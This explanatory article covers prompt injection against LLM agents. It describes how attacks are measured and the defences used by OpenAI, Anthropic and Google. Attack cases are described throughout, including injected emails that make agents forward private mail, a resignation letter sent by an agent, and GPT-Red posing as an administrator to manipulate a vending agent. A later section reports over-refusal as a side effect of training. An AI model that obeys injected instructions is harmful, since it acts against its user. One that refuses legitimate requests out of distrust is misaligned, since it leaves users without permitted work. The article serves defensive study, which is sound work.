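# Why the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google defences against prompt injection lower the success rate without removing the vulnerability

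## What prompt injection is and how its success is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that responds to text with more text. An attacker places instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them although neither its user nor its operator gave them. The attack does the most damage to agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a programmer's terminal. An agent that follows an injected instruction may send, delete or buy something, whereas a chatbot writes something it should not.

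OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop those three products, train their models to resist such attacks and add further checks around them. These measures have lowered the share of attacks that succeed, but none of the three companies describes the problem as solved. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported a large improvement from training and added that no model is completely immune.

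### How an agent works and where the injected text enters

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a developer writes an ordinary program around it and runs the two in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox. The program first gives the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model has no emails to summarise yet, so it produces a tool call. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier, the name of a tool and an input that conforms to the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts.

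According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, outside code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. Here the outside code collects the recent emails and appends their text as a tool result. The model then works from the whole conversation, including the emails, and produces either another tool call or the summary the user wanted. On a long task this loop may repeat many times, and each pass can bring in text that the user has never seen.

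The developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. For example, the software library that OpenAI documents for one of its formats converts the whole conversation, including the model's tool call and the tool's reply, into a single list of tokens. Labels within the sequence record where each part came from. In an early version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application sets these role labels and the model never generates them. Anthropic does this slightly differently, instructing developers to return a tool's output in a new user message, inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. A stranger's email retrieved by a tool therefore arrives in a message with the user's role, and the model has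 to rely on the block's label to distinguish the email from the user's own request.

One of the emails may come from an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email whose hidden text tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the model. Their text enters only through the tool result, which is part of the same sequence as everything else the model reads.

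If the attack fails, the model treats the instruction as part of the email's content, perhaps warns the user about it, and finishes the summary. If the attack works, the model next outputs a tool call to forward the messages. The program running the model receives a valid call to a tool the developer made available, and carries it out unless another check stops it. The user may notice nothing. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the attacker writes the instruction in white text and gets the agent to forward confidential emails before drafting the replies the user asked for.

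In a case like this, the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected instruction. An agent that forwards the messages has fallen for the attack even if it calls the email suspicious, but one that only quotes the instruction in its summary has not. Testers build such cases into scenarios, each with a user task, a set of tools, a place for the injected text and a definition of a successful attack. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside each environment checks whether the injection succeeded, so nobody has to judge the model's prose.

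Attacks with other goals are harder to score. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing whose hidden text gets an agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. Nothing leaves the user's account, so a test that checks only for stolen data would miss the attack, and the bad recommendation may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Origin of the term, and its neighbours

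The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, before most of the agents now vulnerable to it were built. That month Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was asked to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction even when the request warned that the passage might contain tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison was concerned that developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own fixed instructions to whatever a user typed, so the model received both as one string.

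Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a user name, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database software never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In a note added to the first post in April 2023, Willison judged that separate parameters for instructions and data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

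Many of those early cases were direct prompt injection, in which a user overrides the instructions of an application's developer, for instance to make the application reveal its system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that arrive through content an application retrieves, where the user is the victim. It demonstrated them against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser, hidden text on that page was enough to affect the model.

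Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, since either can give an outsider control over what a system does next. They distinguished between leaving the text on a public page for a search to pick up and emailing it straight to the target. They also foresaw that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an injected message to other inboxes, like a computer worm. The inbox attack described above is an indirect injection, the kind that the developers' defences for agents mainly target.

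Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreaker is a user who persuades a model to break its developer's rules, for example by inventing a fictional setting in which the rules supposedly lapse. Willison defines jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection depends on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreaker usually wants something the model should give to nobody. In the inbox attack, the attacker wants an email forwarded, which users request every day. The request is wrong only because of who made it, so a model cannot detect the attack by judging whether forwarding an email is harmful in general.

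The term "prompt injection" has never had a settled meaning. The security company Pillar Security notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover jailbreaking, prompt injection in the narrower sense, or both.

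### Counting successes

Researchers report test results as an attack success rate, which they calculate in three ways. Suppose a test has *S* scenarios and the attacker makes *m* attempts in each.

- The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, *S* × *m*.
- The scenario-level rate is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by *S*.
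- The rate at *k* attempts is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* tries, averaged over the scenarios.

An attack's measured success rate can look very different when counted per attempt rather than per scenario. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts in each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios. The attempt-level rate, which is the chance that a single attempt works, is therefore 0.07%. The scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, is 2 out of 14, or about 14%. In a test of this design, the rate at *k* attempts equals the attempt-level rate when *k* is 1 and the scenario-level rate when *k* is 200.

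The success rate can rise steeply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, gave a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt in a graphical interface without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all the attacks. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, the agent's task and the safeguards in use.

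The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. An agent that never opens the poisoned page has not resisted the attack, so counting that attempt as a failed attack would make the model look more secure than it is. For the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. For the tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

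The measured success rate depends on the kind of attacker at least as much as on how successes are counted. Many tests use a fixed attack set, which is written in advance and replayed unchanged against each model. Such a set is easy to run and lets testers compare models on equal terms, but it measures resistance only to the attacks it contains. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended system responds and revises the attack. Google DeepMind tested several defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, and found that some that did well against the fixed attacks were much less effective against the adaptive ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both warn that fixed tests alone can give a false sense of security.

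Some tests fall between the two. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newest ones without retraining. For its browser tests, Anthropic takes attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and applies them to later models. A successful attack in these tests proves that it carries over from one model to another, but a failed one is weaker evidence, because an attacker working directly on the new model might have found a different attack that works.

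### Why a low rate still matters

An attempt-level rate measures how often one attack succeeds against one agent, but an email is easy to copy. Anthropic uses the inbox example to show that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes, without choosing a victim, and reach every agent that summarises them. If the message works 1% of the time, about ten of those thousand agents will forward their users' mail. At 0.1%, the expected number is one.

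An average success rate can also hide an attack that always works. A rate of 1% across a hundred different attacks might mean that each works once in a hundred tries, or that one works every time and the other ninety-nine never do. In the second case, an attacker who discovers the one that works will send nothing else. Anthropic called a 1% success rate in browser use a "meaningful risk", although it was a marked improvement on earlier versions. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

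Anthropic points out, however, that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Outside attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and each further attempt raises the chance that someone notices. Willison, though sceptical, sees an advantage in OpenAI's ability to watch for new attack patterns across its entire user base, which should shorten the time for which a successful attack keeps working. A lower success rate gives defenders time and makes attacks harder and more expensive, which is the goal Google DeepMind sets for its own work. But it does not give the user of a particular inbox the assurance against prompt injection that a parameterised query gives a database owner against SQL injection.

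The developers pursue that goal partly with software outside the model, such as detectors that inspect incoming content and classifiers that can block a proposed action. Three other defences apply to the model itself. Structured tool schemas require the model's calls to name a known tool and supply arguments of the permitted types. Tool-result tagging marks returned content as data from a tool, so that the model can distinguish the text of an email from the user's request. Refusal training teaches the model to disregard injected instructions and continue with the user's task. It is often part of training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system or developer first and the user second, and gives tool results no authority.

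## Structured tool calls and labelled tool results

Tool schemas and tool-result tagging both work through the format of the conversation between the model and the program that runs it.

### What a tool schema enforces

To give a model a tool, a developer writes a short declaration. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, this consists mainly of a name, a description of when to use the tool, and the schema. A weather tool might take a location, which can be any text, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. Programmers call a fixed list of permitted values an enum. In the guide's sample code, the model supplies both arguments for a tool that sends email, the recipient and the body of the message.

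The model can still produce a call that does not match the declaration, even though OpenAI inserts the declaration into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as a whole number, where Claude might supply the word "two" and break the program. Both companies therefore offer a strict mode, in which software prevents the model from producing a call that does not fit the schema.

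Anthropic's method is grammar-constrained sampling. A model writes a tool call one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws one according to those probabilities. In strict mode, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and discards the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the probability the model gives to token *t*, and *V* is the set of tokens that remain, the software draws from *V* with the probabilities

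*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), where the sum runs over every token *u* in *V*.

Every other token has a probability of zero. When Claude reaches the number of passengers, it can only write a number.

With strict mode on, Anthropic guarantees that each tool call names an available tool and that its input follows the schema. This rules out malformed calls, values outside a permitted list and calls to tools the developer never declared, even if an injected instruction asks for them.

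The guarantee depends on the developer's settings. OpenAI recommends always turning strict mode on, but its two interfaces have different defaults. If the developer leaves the setting out, the Responses interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one and relies on the model to follow the original schema when it cannot. The Chat Completions interface enforces the schema only if the developer turns strict mode on. OpenAI also offers custom tools that accept any text, such as one that runs whatever Python code the model writes. A developer can restrict that text with a grammar, but doing so makes a tool for running arbitrary code less useful.

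Strict mode does not stop the inbox attack. The injected email gets the agent to call the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient and a month of internal messages as the body. The developer declared the tool, both arguments are present, and both are text, so the call is valid. As the formula above shows, strict mode divides the probability of every remaining token by the same sum, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. In a field that accepts any text, almost every token remains. If the injected instruction has made the attacker's address the model's most likely output, it is still the most likely in strict mode.

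### Narrower schemas and what they cost

A developer can do more by declaring a narrower tool. The table shows four versions of the inbox agent, from widest to narrowest.

| What the agent can send | What a successful injection could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Any text to any address | Forward the messages to the attacker | Nothing |
| Any text to a fixed list of colleagues | Send private or misleading text to a colleague | Writing to anyone new |
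| One of three fixed replies to a fixed list of colleagues | Send a colleague the wrong reply | Any message that the three replies do not cover |
| Nothing | Distort the summary | Sending email through the agent |

When the model calls the email tool, strict mode lets it choose only from a fixed list of recipients, so it cannot send the messages straight to the attacker. It may still follow the attacker's instructions and forward them to a listed colleague who should not see them. Removing the free text as well limits what any message can disclose, but it also stops the agent from drafting replies to unusual questions, which may be what the user wanted it for.

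Some restrictions have smaller drawbacks. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their own code already knows. For example, if a customer has selected an order from a menu, the refund tool need not accept an order number, because the program can add it. The advice is meant to make tools more reliable, but it also prevents an attacker from changing the order number. The value must come from a source the attacker does not control. If the program copied a reply address from the attacker's own email, the attacker would still choose the address.

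Developers can also limit which declared tools the model may call in a given request. An agent that only summarises an inbox does not need to send email, so a developer can withhold the tool for sending email until the user asks for a reply. This limits the user little when the task is known in advance, but it does not help when the user asks the agent to read and answer messages in the same request.

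The schemas described so far restrict the calls that the model makes but not the text that tools return, so the whole of the attacker's email still reaches the model. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* suggests restricting that text too, by splitting the work into steps that pass only structured fields to one another. For example, one model might read each email and output only a date and a category from a fixed list. A second model, which has access to the tools, would see those fields but not the email.

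The attacker can still try to influence the first model's choices, perhaps by getting it to classify a fraudulent invoice as urgent, but cannot write new instructions to the second model. However, the second model cannot use any information that the fields leave out. Adding a field for a free-text summary makes the second model more useful, but also lets the attacker send it instructions again. OpenAI concludes that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk, and gives no figure for the reduction.

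Narrow schemas suit agents with narrow jobs, but are much less useful for a coding agent that needs a terminal or a browser agent that must be able to fill in any form. They also have no effect on attacks that need no tool call, such as the apartment listing whose hidden text gets it recommended. In these cases, the model has to recognise which text is data.

### Ways of marking text as data

The simplest way to mark an email as data is to put it between delimiters, such as quotation marks or a pair of tags, and explain in the system prompt that anything between them is not an instruction. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can include it in the email, so that whatever follows it appears to be outside the marked text.

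Anthropic's developer guide, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, recommends addressing this weakness by encoding third-party text as JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. JSON encoding puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside the text to distinguish it from the mark that ends the text, so an attacker can't end the text early by typing a quotation mark.

A program that parses JSON will therefore always find the true end of the email. A language model reads the email without such a parser, receiving the backslash and the quotation mark as more tokens in the sequence, and it has to have learned what they mean. Escaping is useful because it makes the boundary unambiguous, but it cannot make the model act on that boundary.

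*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three ways of making the boundary clearer to the model, together called spotlighting. Spotlighting requires only a program that alters the untrusted text and a system prompt that explains the alteration, so the model does not need retraining.

- Delimiting puts a marker at the beginning and end of the text.
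- Datamarking places a marker throughout the text, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another representation, such as Base64, which turns it into an apparently random string of letters and digits that the model must decode.

With delimiting, a model halfway through a long email may be thousands of tokens away from the nearest marker. Datamarking avoids this by putting a marker between every pair of words. A developer can also choose the marker at random for each request, so an attacker who knows the method still cannot predict it. Encoding makes the email look least like an ordinary instruction, but Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the most capable models, because weaker ones made too many mistakes with encoded text.

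All three forms of spotlighting depend on the model following the explanation in the system prompt. The model has to understand the email to summarise it, so it can still follow an injected instruction even when the email is encoded in Base64. Google DeepMind found that spotlighting, like other defences it tested, was much less effective against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

A research system called StruQ goes further by training the model to recognise the separators. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, built it in two parts. The first is an ordinary program that accepts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data separately, like a parameterised database query. It deletes any copies of the separators from the data, then joins the instruction and data using separators made from tokens reserved for this purpose. Deleting one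 copy can bring the fragments of another together, so the program repeats the search until it finds none.

The second part is a model trained on examples in this format. Chen and colleagues started with models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In some of the examples, they added an instruction to the data and gave a correct response that ignored it, to teach the model that only text in the instruction part counts as an instruction. They designed StruQ for programs that send a model one instruction and one piece of data, not for open-ended conversations. An agent that calls tools repeatedly and receives new untrusted text each time would need an extended version.

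StruQ relies on both software and the model's training. If the filter is complete and the developer has put the email in the data part, ordinary code guarantees that no attacker can forge a separator, whatever the email contains. But the same network then processes both parts, and only its training can stop it from acting on a sentence in the data, so StruQ provides a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query.

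### How the three companies separate instructions from tool results

OpenAI builds a comparable separation into the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every message one of five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program returns. The application sets the role, so an attacker cannot turn an email into a developer message by writing that it is one. However, the developer's code can still put the email in a message with the wrong role, so the roles are only as reliable as that code.

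OpenAI specifies that tool messages have no authority by default, and neither do file attachments, images or quoted text, even in a user's message. The model must treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in an "untrusted_text" block where one is available, and otherwise to format it as JSON, XML or YAML. It warns that without such formatting, it can be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish malicious instructions from the developer's own.

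It is less clear how to follow the first part of this advice, because OpenAI's guide to function calling does not mention the special block or give any guidance on untrusted tool output. It says only that a tool's result should typically be text, in whatever format the developer likes. One developer guessed the syntax and asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether the guess was right, in a post titled *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*.

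Anthropic has no separate role for tools like OpenAI's, so it uses tool-result blocks inside user messages for the same purpose. It tells developers to put third-party content only in these blocks, and never in the system prompt or the ordinary text of a user message. It says Claude's training makes it suitably sceptical of instructions in tool results. An email pasted into ordinary user text would not get the same scepticism.

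The label restricts how developers can use tool results. Anthropic warns them not to put their own instructions there, because Claude may ignore them or report them as a possible injection. Developers should send these instructions in a user message instead.

OpenAI's guide to agent safety tells developers to pass untrusted input through user messages rather than developer messages, which carry more authority. This limits the damage, but a user message still has more authority than a tool result. A developer who moves a stranger's email from the developer message to plain text in the user message has followed this advice but is still presenting the email as something the user wrote. The Model Spec's advice to quote or encode untrusted text solves this problem, but the developer has to read both documents.

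Anthropic and OpenAI also recommend giving the model more information than a single label can carry. Anthropic suggests stating what the content is and where it came from, for example that it is the body of an email from an unknown sender. It also suggests using the system prompt to tell Claude to report any instructions it finds in retrieved content instead of following them. OpenAI asks developers to describe how trustworthy each tool is and how much the user is likely to know about its output. These descriptions are ordinary text, and they work only if the model takes them into account.

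Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a related technique, "security thought reinforcement", for Gemini in Google's own products. Google surrounds the content with security instructions that remind the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions in the text. This resembles the explanatory part of spotlighting, although Google does not describe altering the content or explain how it protects the boundary between the content and the reminder. Developers who build their own agents on Gemini can also declare functions with schemas and return the results in a dedicated part of the conversation.

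| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tool output goes | A message with the tool role | A tool-result block inside a user message | A dedicated function-response part |
| Published rule for instructions found there | No authority unless someone with authority delegates it | Claude is trained to be sceptical of them | Reminders around the content direct Gemini to ignore hostile ones |
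| Advice or practice for marking untrusted text | Special blocks, JSON, XML or YAML | Tool-result blocks, with JSON encoding inside them | Security instructions around the content |

Users often want a model to follow some of the instructions in a tool result, so none of these labels can mean that it should ignore them all. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's files, which the agent reads through a tool. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2025 to allow for this. According to its *Model Release Notes*, models may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this matches what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on later revisions, up to August 2026, mention no change to this rule.

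The model therefore has to judge how far to trust each source. OpenAI considers an instruction file in the project's current directory more trustworthy than a stray file in a downloads folder, and says the model should not trust a random web page at all. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that would weaken the company's account security. The page is correctly labelled as tool output, and the user has explicitly delegated authority to it. The model is supposed to notice that the new steps make no sense as security advice and ask the user before doing anything.

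Labels do not help when the user pastes the attacker's text into their own message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user copies an article into a request for an email summary, without noticing that the article ends with an instruction to search their mail and forward the results. The application correctly labels the whole message as the user's. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the article begins, treat it as quoted text, and check before acting on the instruction. But OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a set of aims it trains its models towards, and acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully meet them.

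## Training models to disregard injected instructions

A label on a tool result helps only if the model has learned how to respond to the label. Developers teach this through refusal training, in which the model attempts many tasks that contain injected instructions.

### What the training rewards

Most current versions use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To train the inbox agent, a developer could build a simulated inbox containing a malicious email and ask the model for a summary. The grader would check whether the model forwarded any messages and whether its summary was accurate.

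The grader has to reward the model for finishing the user's task as well as penalise it for obeying the attacker. If it checked only for forwarded messages, a model that abandoned the summary whenever an email looked suspicious would get full marks. That model would keep the messages private, but anyone who could send an email could stop the agent from working. The name "refusal training" is a little misleading, because the model should refuse the injected instruction but not the user's request. Developers also need harmless examples that resemble attacks, to check that the model has not started refusing legitimate requests.

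### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that models were vulnerable to prompt injection because they often gave text from untrusted sources the same priority as the developer's. It compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. It proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's text above text from untrusted sources.

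A model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from injections but of little use. Wallace and colleagues therefore proposed that a model should follow aligned instructions, which fit the goals of higher-ranked instructions, and ignore misaligned ones, which oppose those goals or are unrelated to them. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks, but ignore a request to become a gardening assistant. The model should refuse only when it has no other way to proceed.

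In the training examples for aligned instructions, a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into parts placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The model was trained to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it had to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen them.

They applied the same idea to web browsing. They took existing examples of a model using search results, trained a second model to insert instructions into those results, and kept the original answer as the correct one. By this standard, a model has ignored an injection when it gives the answer it would have given without the inserted instructions.

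Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance improved in all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved against injections through tools other than the browser, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Training worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, but they thought the trained models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

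This early training treated every instruction in a tool result as misaligned. Since OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2025, its models also have to learn when to follow one.

OpenAI also added a level for developers, between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, stated the resulting rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions at level *i* allow, counting from the highest level down. Then

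*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level's instructions narrow the choice of responses. If they would leave none, the model disregards that level's instructions. For example, if a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model follows the developer's instruction and disregards the user's.

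The rule applies only when instructions conflict, and an injected instruction may not conflict with any other. An agent can summarise an inbox and also forward the messages, so the rule, taken literally, would not stop it from following an attacker's instruction to forward them. To reject that instruction, the model must either apply the Model Spec's separate principle that tool results have no authority by default, or infer that a user who asks for a summary does not want anything sent.

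OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three difficulties in training a model to follow the hierarchy. The model may fail a task because the instructions are too complicated, even though it understands their ranking. If another model grades the responses, it may make mistakes. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything that looks risky.

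Guo and colleagues therefore used simple instructions, such as to include a particular word or never reveal a PIN, and wrote short programs to check the responses. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the defending model break its instruction. The attacker could test a limited number of drafts on the current version of the defender and revise them before submitting one.

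Training GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's models, with this method produced GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy was 94.1%, compared with 84.1% for GPT-5-Mini. Although the training tasks were mostly about the wording of a response, the model also became better at resisting injections in tool results. Its score on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, an academic test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

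### The cost in wrongly refused requests

A model that has learned to distrust instructions may refuse harmless ones. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included training examples that look forbidden but are not, such as a prompt containing a password and a statement that it is not confidential. They also trained a version without these examples, and the table compares the two. Scores are averages from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

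| | With the harmless examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to conflicting instructions | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Avoidance of wrongful refusals | 0.950 | 0.831 |
| Safety of responses | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| Helpfulness of responses | 0.773 | 0.613 |

A developer who looked only at resistance and safety would have chosen the version that wrongly refuses more requests.

GPT-5-Mini-R, which was trained with the harmless examples, still lost some quality in ordinary conversation. In OpenAI's tests on questions typical of ChatGPT, its answers beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% for GPT-5-Mini. A score for how well its style matched users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, while its results in science and mathematics hardly changed. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed most harmless instructions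 nearly as well as before but did worse on two sets of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

These tests mostly measure whether a model answers users' questions. An agent can also be too cautious about tool results, for example by ignoring a project's coding conventions because it found them in a file. Guo and colleagues' tests for wrongful refusals do not cover this, since they change a higher-priority instruction so that it no longer conflicts with the lower-priority one.

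### Automated attackers for browser agents

This training needs a steady supply of new attacks, because a model can learn to recognise a small set without getting better at resisting others. Anthropic trains Claude by reinforcement learning on simulated web content that contains injections. Claude earns a reward when it identifies a malicious instruction and refuses to comply, even if the instruction is made to look urgent or authoritative. Anthropic's account of the training does not include a reward for finishing the user's task. Google fine-tunes Gemini on injections produced by automated attacks.

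When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI has put more effort into automating the search. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to offer an automated method for finding indirect injections. They first generated a variety of goals for the attacker, then trained a model to write attacks that achieve them. Each goal had its own reward function, so they could score attacks on many goals during training.

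A year later, OpenAI was using a trained attacker against the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as a language model that learns from its successes and failures. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on content containing the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can use this record to revise its draft several times before submitting a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

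In one example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers got a model to produce a certain phrase or make a single unintended tool call, but this one could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish success rates from before and after the update. It said that prompt injection, like online scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever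 be fully 'solved'".

### GPT-Red

OpenAI used the Atlas attacker to search for weaknesses in an agent, then trained the agent on what the attacker found. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained alongside the models being attacked. In this method, called self-play, the attacker has to find better attacks as the defenders improve, and those attacks become harder training material for the defenders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of training as follows:

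1. The software selects a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to upload private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It has a limited number of tries.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red then gets no reward.
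4. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender continues with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. The software updates both models according to their rewards.

OpenAI built most of these scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. It started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent main models.

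In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using several defenders led the attacker to search for weaknesses specific to each. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

To measure GPT-Red's strength as an attacker, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

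Part of this difference comes from GPT-Red's ability to test its drafts on the target, GPT-5.1, before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers without this access and much better with it. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it has not considered. The result therefore challenges Anthropic's view of automated attackers when the scenario is given, but not when the attacker has to come up with one.

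OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent called Vendy, which Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but a test on one agent cannot show how often this would happen.

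OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, one version of which is called Sol. The table gives the success rates of several kinds of attack against the trained model. The success rate of indirect attacks on Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reported on an update to the model's system card. The other figures come from OpenAI's announcement and paper.

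| Attacks | Success rate against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% (Sol) |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks | Below 10% (Sol), down from above 95% against GPT-5.1 |
| Indirect attacks and tasks withheld from training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error |

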